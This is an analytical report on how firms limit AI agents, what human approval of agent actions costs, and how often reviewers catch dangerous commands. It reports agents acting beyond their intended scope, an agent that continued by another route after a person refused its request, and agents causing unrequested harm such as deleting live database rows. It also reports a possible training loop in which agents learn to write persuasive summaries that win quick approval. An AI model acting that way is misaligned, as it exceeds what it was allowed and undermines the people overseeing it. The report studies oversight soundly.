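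Illumio also asked whether firms had loosened their approval requirements, so the 70% doesn't measure how strict those requirements are now. It would include a firm that stopped requiring approval for password resets but still requires it for everything else, while a firm that never required approval for anything could honestly answer no.

The Avanade figures cover far more than agents, including chatbots, predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries. Of the managers surveyed, 56% said their robotic process automation could act without routine review or complete whole processes without approval. Such software has worked that way for years, since there would be little point in approving each entry. The question also combined agents that act "within defined rules", which may be under tight control, with agents that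 finish a process without human approval, which may not be.

Respondents give more cautious answers to narrower questions. Darktrace, another security vendor, asked security professionals how much autonomy AI had in their security operations center, the team that watches for attacks. Only 14% said it could act independently, including taking some steps to fix problems, while 70% said it acted with human approval. Executives, who are furthest from the work, were more likely to say it could act independently, at 18%. In Illumio's survey, about three in ten organizations said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking, though fewer may actually do so.

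Together, the surveys suggest that most large firms in 2026 restricted what their agents could access, and that most had stopped requiring approval for at least some of what agents did within those limits. None shows what share of consequential actions agents take without human approval.

The bounds may also be looser than firms believe. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but just 33% granted access on that basis. So at least 61% were confident without following the practice that would justify it. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* adds that firms not following this practice relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. It also reports that 14% let agents connect to outside tools and data without restriction. Agents had acted outside their intended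 scope at 65% of the organizations. According to TechInformed, that figure is made up of 29% that reported a measurable effect and 36% that caught the problem before it did real harm.

### Why firms say they hold agents back

How long the limits last depends partly on whether firms adopt them to guard against unreliable agents, to contain damage or to keep people informed. Limits that guard against unreliability become less useful as agents improve, but those that keep people informed could be worth keeping even with an excellent agent.

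Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five categories by their importance for continuing to develop and deploy a system. Of the 29 people who answered, 11 (38%) ranked core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Five (17%) ranked compliance and user trust first, and one (3%) ranked transparency and governance first. The sample is small, but the difference between 11 and one is too large to be an accident of who replied.

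The ranking's implications for limits are less clear, because nobody asked these respondents why they restrict their agents. An engineer who puts performance first may restrict an agent for a different reason, such as a rule from the legal department. The ranking also splits what makes an agent legible across categories, with explaining decisions under transparency and governance, and keeping track of data and settings for audits under data and model integrity. "Core technical performance" covers speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability.

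In interviews, teams said they chose structured workflows to keep agents controllable and to let experts check the work, both of which they wanted for reliability. Teams focused on getting correct output, and security was often a by-product, because an agent that could only read was also safer.

People are involved in these systems mainly to control quality. Some teams have a second model score each answer, then send an expert the doubtful ones and a random sample of the confident ones. The expert has to judge the answer, but doesn't need to know how the agent reached it. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to check output, making it the most common method. These teams want the result to be legible, whereas a firm that has to explain to a regulator why an agent turned down a claim needs a record of the process.

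Executives interviewed in Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) emphasized limiting errors and damage. Vineet Moroney of the software firm Xoriant said errors stay contained when agents work in processes where each input has only one correct output. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI thought the bigger challenge was containing the damage from a wrong decision, for example by using several specialized agents with narrow access instead of one with access to everything. Neither measure requires anyone to understand the agent's reasons.

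Security worries seem to change how firms deploy agents more than whether they do. Apono, which sells tools for managing access, found that 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption, report finds*. That is a low bar, since a single extra review counts. In the EMA survey, only 2.5% of organizations had paused deployment over risk or governance, as SecureWorld reports. But firms had ended or indefinitely suspended about 30% of individual pilots, and security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases.

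Some leaders say they want to keep control for its own sake. HFS asked leaders what held them back from delegating more of their own work to an agent. Concerns about privacy and behavior tracking came first, at 47%, followed by errors that could affect customers, performance or compliance, at 40%. But 29% said delegating would reduce their visibility or influence, and 28% wanted to keep final control or oversight. Only 14% said they didn't fully trust AI to make the right decisions. These answers are about a manager's own tasks, and "visibility or influence" may refer to status as much as information. Still, better models would do little to remove the wish for final control. This fits the argument that owners keep the last word even over capable subordinates.

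Managers in the Avanade survey also gave governance more weight than the engineers did. Of these managers, 45% named strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Managers have good reason to sound responsible in a survey, but the difference between them and the engineers may also be real, because managers have to answer for what an agent does while engineers have to make it work.

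### What the audit figures imply

Many firms can't see everything their agents do, though they should be able to if they restricted agents mainly for that purpose. In Illumio's survey, 84% said that they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility but couldn't see and audit every action.

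The two answers don't strictly conflict. A company may know that an agent uses the customer database every day without being able to list each record it opened. "Every action" is also a demanding standard, and a firm that could audit 99% of actions would have to say no. But other surveys with different wording found similar gaps:

- In the EMA survey, just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents.
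- Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, reported the finding in that headline in November.
- Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company, found that only 23% of leaders claimed complete oversight of their active agents.

These figures measure slightly different things, and most come from companies that sell monitoring or security. But they all suggest that a large share of firms use agents whose actions they couldn't fully reconstruct.

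The gap would make sense if firms chose limits for reliability and containment. Read-only access, a sandbox or a cap on refunds works without a good log, so a firm could restrict its agents tightly and never keep one. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted what the agent could do and checked what it produced, which seems to roughly fit this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that firms limit agents because they can't tell what the agents are doing. Such a firm might keep an agent away from sensitive data, for example. The limits would then be a substitute for monitoring, and the firm would loosen them if its monitoring improved. The published figures can't show which explanation is right, because they don't compare the limits set by firms that can audit every action with those set by other firms.

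Two pieces of evidence hint that agents have more autonomy where people can monitor them better. Caro-Burnett's comparison of AI products found more autonomy in those with richer tools for directing and watching the AI. In the HFS survey, 59% of the most advanced companies were comfortable giving agents access to sensitive data, compared with 7% of the least advanced, and HFS associates the advanced group with good monitoring of agents. But that group is only 6% of the sample, or about 30 companies. HFS also lists comfort with autonomous decisions among the group's typical traits, so its greater willingness to trust agents with data is unsurprising.

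Firms' choice of controls also suggests that legibility isn't their main aim. When Illumio asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI, instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, though most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. A written list of permissions is one of the few limits that an outsider can read and check. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, blames the effort involved. He says companies find it hard to specify what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work, so they plan to tighten its access later and rarely do.

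Firms seldom mention better monitoring even when they describe what goes wrong between people and agents. When HFS asked about the biggest challenges in getting the two to work together, the most common answers were lack of training (40%) and unclear responsibility (37%). Only 15% named insufficient monitoring, and 13% said that agents couldn't explain their decisions in ways people understand. These low figures probably don't mean that firms have solved the problem, since Deloitte found in a 2026 report that just 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders had a mature model for governing agents.

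Firms seem to restrict agents to make them reliable and prevent damage, and to seek legibility only where it helps them check results. That weakens the case that today's limits will last as agents improve, especially for step caps and fixed workflows, whose value depends mostly on how often agents make mistakes. The case is stronger for limits on sensitive data, because even a rare leak can do serious damage. The HFS survey offers limited evidence about which concerns last. Across all companies, the most common barrier to wider use of agents was data and infrastructure that weren't ready, at 44%. Cybersecurity was second at 39%, and regulation was much lower at 18%. Among the roughly 30 most advanced companies, cybersecurity came first, regulation second, and data and infrastructure third.

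## What the restrictions cost

Limits on an agent create four problems for a firm. People spend time reviewing what the agent proposes to do. The agent waits for their answer, and so does anyone who needs its work. Employees do some tasks themselves that the agent could have done, because the limits make delegating them too much trouble. And employees who get tired of the limits find ways around them, which leaves the firm with less protection than its managers believe it has.

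Review time and waiting time are fairly easy to measure, since a system can record when the agent asked and when somebody answered. Settings files show some of the workarounds, but there is no record of the tasks that nobody gave to the agent.

### What Anthropic's 25% counts

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that someone submits for others to check and merge into a program.

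The announcement doesn't specify whether "ship" means submitting a pull request or getting it merged. It also doesn't give a time period or comparison group. Auto mode users may have shipped more than colleagues who approved actions by hand, or more than they themselves did before switching.

If the comparison is with colleagues, the adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Until August, everyone who used auto mode had chosen it or worked for a company that had. Experienced users were already about twice as likely as new ones to let Claude Code run without manual approval. Experienced users may also get more out of it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice. People like that would probably submit more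 pull requests whatever their settings.

If the 25% comes from comparing people's work with their own earlier work, it includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. In the same study, the estimated value of an average session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, as models improved and people used the tool for different work.

Some people who switched to auto mode may not have been approving anything before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode is more restrictive for these users, so looser limits can't explain any increase in their output.

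Pull requests are also an uneven measure, since one may fix a typo and another may rebuild a payment system. Each one needs a reviewer. Adobe, for example, runs auto mode so that its engineers receive finished pull requests to review. If a team goes from 40 pull requests a week to 50 and each takes half an hour to check, it has five more hours of review a week. People therefore spend some of the time they save on approvals reviewing finished work.

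A better test would give the same agent the same tasks under tight and loose limits, with the limits assigned at random. Benchmark tests of access controls come close, and some of the coarser controls in them prevent agents from completing a third or more of the tasks. But those tests don't include delays from waiting for a person to respond. An agent that doesn't have to stop probably gets more done, so some of the 25% is likely to be real, but the figure can't show how much.

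### Waiting, avoidance and workarounds

According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of them. The announcement doesn't include how long each decision takes, but 100 decisions would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds each, or an hour and 40 minutes at a minute each. The time matters because many prompts arrive while the developer is concentrating on something else.

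Waiting for an approval can take much longer than reviewing the request. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. If such an agent needed approval at 11 p.m. and its engineer arrived at 9 a.m., a ten-second decision would hold the agent up for ten hours. During the day, the same request might waste almost no time, because the engineer would answer at once or get on with other work. To estimate the effect of these delays, a firm needs to know how long each request waited and whether anyone needed the result, as well as how many approvals there were.

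The evidence on tasks that people never hand over to AI is indirect. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work manually, while another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Those who bypassed the tools may have been avoiding approval steps, but they may equally have distrusted the tools, found them slow, or preferred to do the work themselves. The 54% therefore can't all be attributed to restrictions, though some of it could be.

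Keeping a task with a person is not always a loss, either. Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 randomized experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is an outdated estimate of their effect. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on employees' estimates of how much time they lose to a restriction, because the developers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

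There is better evidence of workarounds. In Claude Code, a user can write a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules that amount to the same thing, such as allowing any Python program, which can delete files as easily as a shell command can. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection. If they cover only those with rules, about a quarter of active users did.

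These settings are ordinary features of the product, and many of the people who use them have no employer whose rules they could break. They become workarounds when a firm relies on the prompts. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping permission checks entirely. A firm in that position loses time and goodwill to the prompts, which protect it only when employees are patient enough to keep them on.

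### What delay did to purchasing and software

Research on people offers cleaner comparisons, because economists have been able to change who approves what and measure the result. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices, and a separate government accounting office had to approve their paperwork before anyone got paid. The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, shifting authority to them from the accounting office, and offered others bonuses for good performance.

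Autonomy lowered the prices officers paid by 9% without lowering the quality of what they bought. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect, except where the monitor didn't cause delays. One plausible reason for the lower prices is that sellers charge more when they expect to wait for payment.

The 9% is a net figure. Sellers would have passed on at least some of the cost of any extra kickbacks in higher prices, yet prices still fell. So in Punjab, requiring approval beforehand cost more than it saved, at least on this measure. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. It also warns that jobs with more autonomy might attract dishonest officers over time, which a short experiment wouldn't show.

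An AI agent doesn't apply for the job or take kickbacks, so those considerations don't carry over, but the problem of delay does because it depended on the monitor. A slow approver holds up software just as much as a purchasing officer. In the experiment, the same rule did much more harm under some monitors than under others, which suggests that a firm should measure how slow its approvers are before deciding whether to keep them.

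Software teams are a closer precedent, because their approvers judge changes to live computer systems, as many agents' approvers do. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. Its *Accelerate* report (2019) compared organizations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes with those that didn't. Respondents whose organizations required this approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It found support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release changes less often and in larger batches, and that larger batches are more likely to fail.

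An earlier book, also called *Accelerate*, reached much the same conclusion in 2018. According to a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, outside approval was correlated with lower speed and longer recovery times after failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

These are survey correlations, and there are reasons to discount them. DORA rates performance partly by speed, so a process that makes teams wait will lower their rating almost by definition. Cause and effect may also run the other way. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after failed releases, so unreliable teams would have more approvals even if the approvals worked. The report draws on six years of research and more than 31,000 professionals (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), but its measures of formal and lightweight approval were new that year, so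 the 2.6 figure is based on a much smaller group.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

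Those two rates don't show that the boards were useless. Major changes are more complex, and 3.8% is the rate after review. Nobody knows whether it would have been 4% or 10% without the boards, because the rejected changes never went live. The emergency changes are more informative, because firms sped up some of the usual checks for about 33,000 of them. Of these, 1.5% caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that people may have been more careful with emergencies, or that firms didn't open a second incident when one was already under way. Still, if the full process prevented a large share of failures, the rushed changes would probably have failed noticeably more often.

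Some of the FCA's findings support control. Firms had fewer incidents per change if their governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year or if they managed risk continuously. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also did better. This fits the view that steady, well-understood oversight helps, while periodic meetings of distant approvers mostly add delay.

How much of this applies to agents depends on who approves their actions. In its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, DORA explains that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends review by a teammate, backed by automated tests. An engineer who approves the actions of an agent working on the engineer's own task is closer to the teammate than to the board. The evidence is therefore a reason not to send agents' requests to a central committee, but it gives little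 reason to oppose approval by the person who set the task.

The finding about batches may carry over too. An engineer who is tired of answering 20 prompts can ask the agent to put all 20 commands into one script, which needs only one approval. Mistakes are harder to spot in the script, but a firm that counted approvals would conclude that its agents had become less of a burden.

DORA also found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the top performers. Some of that is probably because well-run organizations are clear about most things. But firms that keep their approvals could still publish a list of which agent actions need approval, and from whom. This would take little effort and spare employees from guessing.

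### Mistaken refusals and resentment

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting a correct decision. Hiring offers unusually good data on this because employers can see how each recruit turned out. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

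Introducing the test lengthened the time new employees stayed by about 25%. That matters in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are paid training. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers while the test was in use, and counted how often each manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. Managers who made such exceptions at a rate one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or roughly six days less for a typical worker.

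The researchers did not randomly assign managers to make more exceptions, and their data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would look like one who had ignored the test. To check for this, they looked only at applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held.

The researchers also compared applicants from the same pool. Managers sometimes chose a red applicant over green and yellow ones, who were hired only in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows about 12% longer. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made exceptions were hiring more productive people.

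An engineer who rejects an agent's proposal is acting much like a hiring manager who overrules a job test, and may be wrong just as often. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, so few of those rejections can be mistakes. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so mistaken rejections would do most of their damage at that stage. But rejecting a plan may be more justified than overruling a job test. The engineer knows what the program is for, while the hiring managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired and had little chance to learn from their errors. Hoffman and colleagues also expect human judgment to be more valuable in complex work.

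Control can also make people less willing to cooperate. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player 120 points to share with a recipient, who received double whatever the giver passed on. The recipient could set a minimum beforehand. When the recipient set a minimum of five points, givers passed on about 12 on average, compared with about 25 when the recipient set none. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were nearly the same, because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. Most of the givers who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust.

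Software has no goodwill to lose, so the result can't apply to the agent. It could apply to the employee who uses the agent and has to ask permission for every command, but even in people the effect may be mostly confined to the laboratory. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little support for it in real labor markets. Employees who switch off permission prompts are more likely to do it to save time than because the prompts offend them.

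### An estimate for one team

Suppose a team of ten engineers uses a coding agent that asks before it runs commands. Anthropic's study found about four prompts from the user in a typical session and about ten actions by the agent after each. With five sessions a day and a quarter of actions needing approval, each engineer gets 50 requests a day, which is within Anthropic's "dozens or hundreds". Most of the other inputs are guesses:

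| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per week for the team | 2,500 | Assumed, guided by Anthropic's session data |
| Time to read and answer each | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Time each request waits for attention | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Share of waiting time in which the engineer is idle | 10% | Assumed |
| Cost of an engineer's time | $100 per hour | Assumed |
| Harmful actions among those needing approval | 1 in 2,000 | Assumed |
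| Average loss from a harmful action | $500 | Assumed |
| Share of harmful actions that people stop | 13.6% | Anthropic's experiment with paid testers |

The engineers spend 6.9 hours a week answering requests, and they lose another 4.2 hours because the agents spend 41.7 hours waiting. Together, this takes 11.1 hours of the engineers' time a week, which costs about $1,110. The team faces 1.25 harmful actions a week and stops 13.6% of them, which saves $85 a week.

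On these numbers, requiring the engineers' approval costs more than it saves. The engineers might be much more attentive than the testers, who had no code of their own at stake, but even a perfect reviewer would save only $625 a week. In the same experiment, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, which would save this team about $556 a week. At the five cents per review assumed earlier, auto mode would cost $125 a week, plus the trouble of any needless blocks.

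As in the earlier example, rare disasters could reverse the result. If the agent also tried to destroy a $1 million database more than about once every two and a half years, approvals would pay for themselves even if people stopped only 13.6% of those attempts.

Workarounds change the totals but not the balance. If engineers skip approval in a quarter of sessions, and those sessions are no riskier than the rest, the hours lost fall to 8.3 and the savings fall to $64. The firm loses less protection than this if engineers skip approval mainly on routine work, and more if they skip it when rushing to fix a live system.

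Ten engineers work about 400 hours a week, so getting back 11 hours would raise their output by about 3%, well below Anthropic's 25%. Approvals alone could explain the 25% only if they took up 80 hours a week, or nearly two minutes per request. That is possible if each interruption breaks an engineer's concentration, or if agents often sit idle overnight. Otherwise, most of the 25% must come from tasks people hand over only when the agent can run alone, or from differences between the people who chose auto mode and those who didn't.

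DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and the team could avoid it by requiring approval only for the 50 riskiest actions a week. Suppose an engineer spends five minutes on each request, each request waits half an hour, and 10% of the waiting time is again lost. Approvals would then take 6.7 hours a week, at a cost of $667. If one in 500 of these actions is harmful, the average loss is $20,000, and the engineer stops half of the harmful ones, approval would save $1,000 a week. The team would spend 40% less time on approvals than before, and the approvals would now save more than they cost.

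## Whether human approval catches harmful actions

In the example of the ten engineers, approvals were worthwhile only when the engineers reviewed a few risky actions and stopped half of the harmful ones. Critics of human approval doubt that reviewers usually catch that many. They argue that making an agent wait for approval loses useful work for little benefit, because the reviewer seldom stops anything harmful and learns little about what the agent is doing.

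Two publications from the summer of 2026 make this case. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent wears down the very abilities that supervision requires. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that people can step in usefully only if they know how the agent tends to fail, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into ways of stepping in, such as prompts and pause buttons. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. (Samir Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent of each other.)

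### The test with 1,053 people

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with careful review because most commands are harmless. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of actions. The same users reject 39% of plans, which is more informative. People evidently push back when they have something to judge, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

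To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while Auto mode, the automated reviewer, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

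Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Some of the drop could come from people who click through prompts quickly, since they are more likely to reach the later ones, but fatigue or habit is the more obvious explanation.

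Adding a person behind auto mode, the automated reviewer, would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. People approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the catch rate at an ordinary firm. Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study, and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers had nothing to lose if the code disappeared, because it wasn't theirs. They might also reasonably have assumed that no command could do real harm in a test environment. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often aren't. With so many testers, chance could move the result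 by only about two percentage points, so any serious error comes from the setup.

Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that even with the automated reviewer, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That may be sound advice if people review only a few such changes and take their time, but the study didn't test human reviewers under those conditions.

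Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had a higher rate of harm at every level of severity.

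This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode but 250 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer. Each mode would then have about six sessions with serious harm, so neither would be safer.

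### What a low catch rate does to the break-even point

If a review costs $5, a harmful action costs $500 and reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, review breaks even when 1.25% of actions are harmful. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, it breaks even at 5 / (0.136 × 500), or about 7.4%, which is roughly one action in 14. Few firms would keep using an agent that attempted harmful actions that often.

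The 7.4% break-even share assumes that people spend $5 worth of attention on each action and still miss nearly every harmful one. Approving by reflex costs much less. In the example of the ten engineers, each approval cost about 44 cents, which would lower the break-even share to about 0.65%, or one action in 150. That is still 13 times the rate of harmful actions assumed for that team, so careless approval would cost more than the harm it prevents.

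People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. Excluding one very mild case, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, they blocked about 68%.

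Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they soon had reason to pay attention. The prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. Participants had also just answered questions about when they would want an assistant to ask first. An engineer who sees one harmful request in 2,000, written as a line of code, has none of these advantages, so 59.6% is probably close to the best a firm could expect from routine approvals.

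| Reviewers | Catch rate | Share of harmful actions needed to justify a $5 review of a $500 risk |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier invented example | 80% | 1.25% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% |

The catch rate therefore depends partly on how many requests a firm sends to its reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second safeguard's routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, though most people would call that safeguard safer. A firm that adds approval gates can end up stopping fewer harmful actions.

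Reviewers also disagree about what counts as risky. When several people labeled 125 agent actions for the same paper, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent inattention may be disagreement about which risks are acceptable, but that can't explain why the testers approved clearly dangerous commands.

### Why people approve what they shouldn't

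The testers could see the danger on the screen and mostly approved it anyway, so they lacked attention rather than the knowledge that Passi and Singh emphasize. In ordinary use, people can lack both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let every action run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often approval works.

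Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't seem to be more careful than others when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the less careful reviewers. A difference that small could easily be chance. A deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code, so a firm can't count on careful code review to catch it.

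Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely than others to approve without close review.

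The survey found that developers who gave agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review and weren't more likely to use other safeguards. The responses were self-reported by volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of them as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect. Still, people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness in a survey, so approval without close review may well be more common than reported.

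Firms may also misread repeated approval as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Microsoft advises firms to let an agent act alone on the kinds of action people consistently approve, but if people approve out of habit, their approvals are weak evidence that the actions were safe.

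Even refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what it proposed. One person interviewed for the same study refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The person couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. If agents can reach the same result another way, a catch rate that counts refusals will overstate how much harm people prevent.

### Whether supervision wears people down

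Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with time. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation leaves people only the rare cases it can't handle, and takes away the routine work that would have prepared them, a point Catalini and colleagues also make. An agent's user also has to get work done while watching for danger, and trying to finish the work encourages quick approval.

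Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the decline in reviewers' attention. AI companies train models partly on people's reactions. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because the summary sounds confident, and the company treats that approval as success, the next model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers may then look even less closely, without anyone having intended it. The same training could also lead agents to slant their advice, as Dessein's subordinate does. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and no study they cite has traced the whole loop.

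The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is mostly indirect, including studies of pilots, doctors and people who write essays with chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated aid was wrong, even though they had the information to check it. These studies show that trained people readily defer to a machine, but not that their skills had faded.

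Real code reviews offer something closer to a long-term measure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they gained experience. Their approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But agents were also improving, and reviewers should approve more changes when the code is better. The paper calls the pattern suggestive of habituation but doesn't claim to have ruled out this explanation.

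The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because rest helps tired reviewers but doesn't restore skills lost through lack of practice. The drop from 17% to 5% within a session looks like fatigue or boredom. If a reviewer's catch rate returns to normal the next morning, a firm can fix much of the problem with breaks, rotation and fewer prompts. If it keeps falling from month to month, the firm needs to have people do some of the work without AI, as airlines require pilots to fly by hand. A firm could find out which is happening by testing the same reviewers repeatedly, since a single session with each tester can't show whether the catch rate recovers.

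Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action in the middle of a long task. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people can't do it. Their stronger point is that agents change quickly, so a reviewer who has learned how one model fails may soon be supervising another that fails differently.

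### The price of attention

Even rested, skilled people need a reason to look closely at work that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Huang and colleagues model the same conflict, in which workers stop checking while their employer still wants them to.

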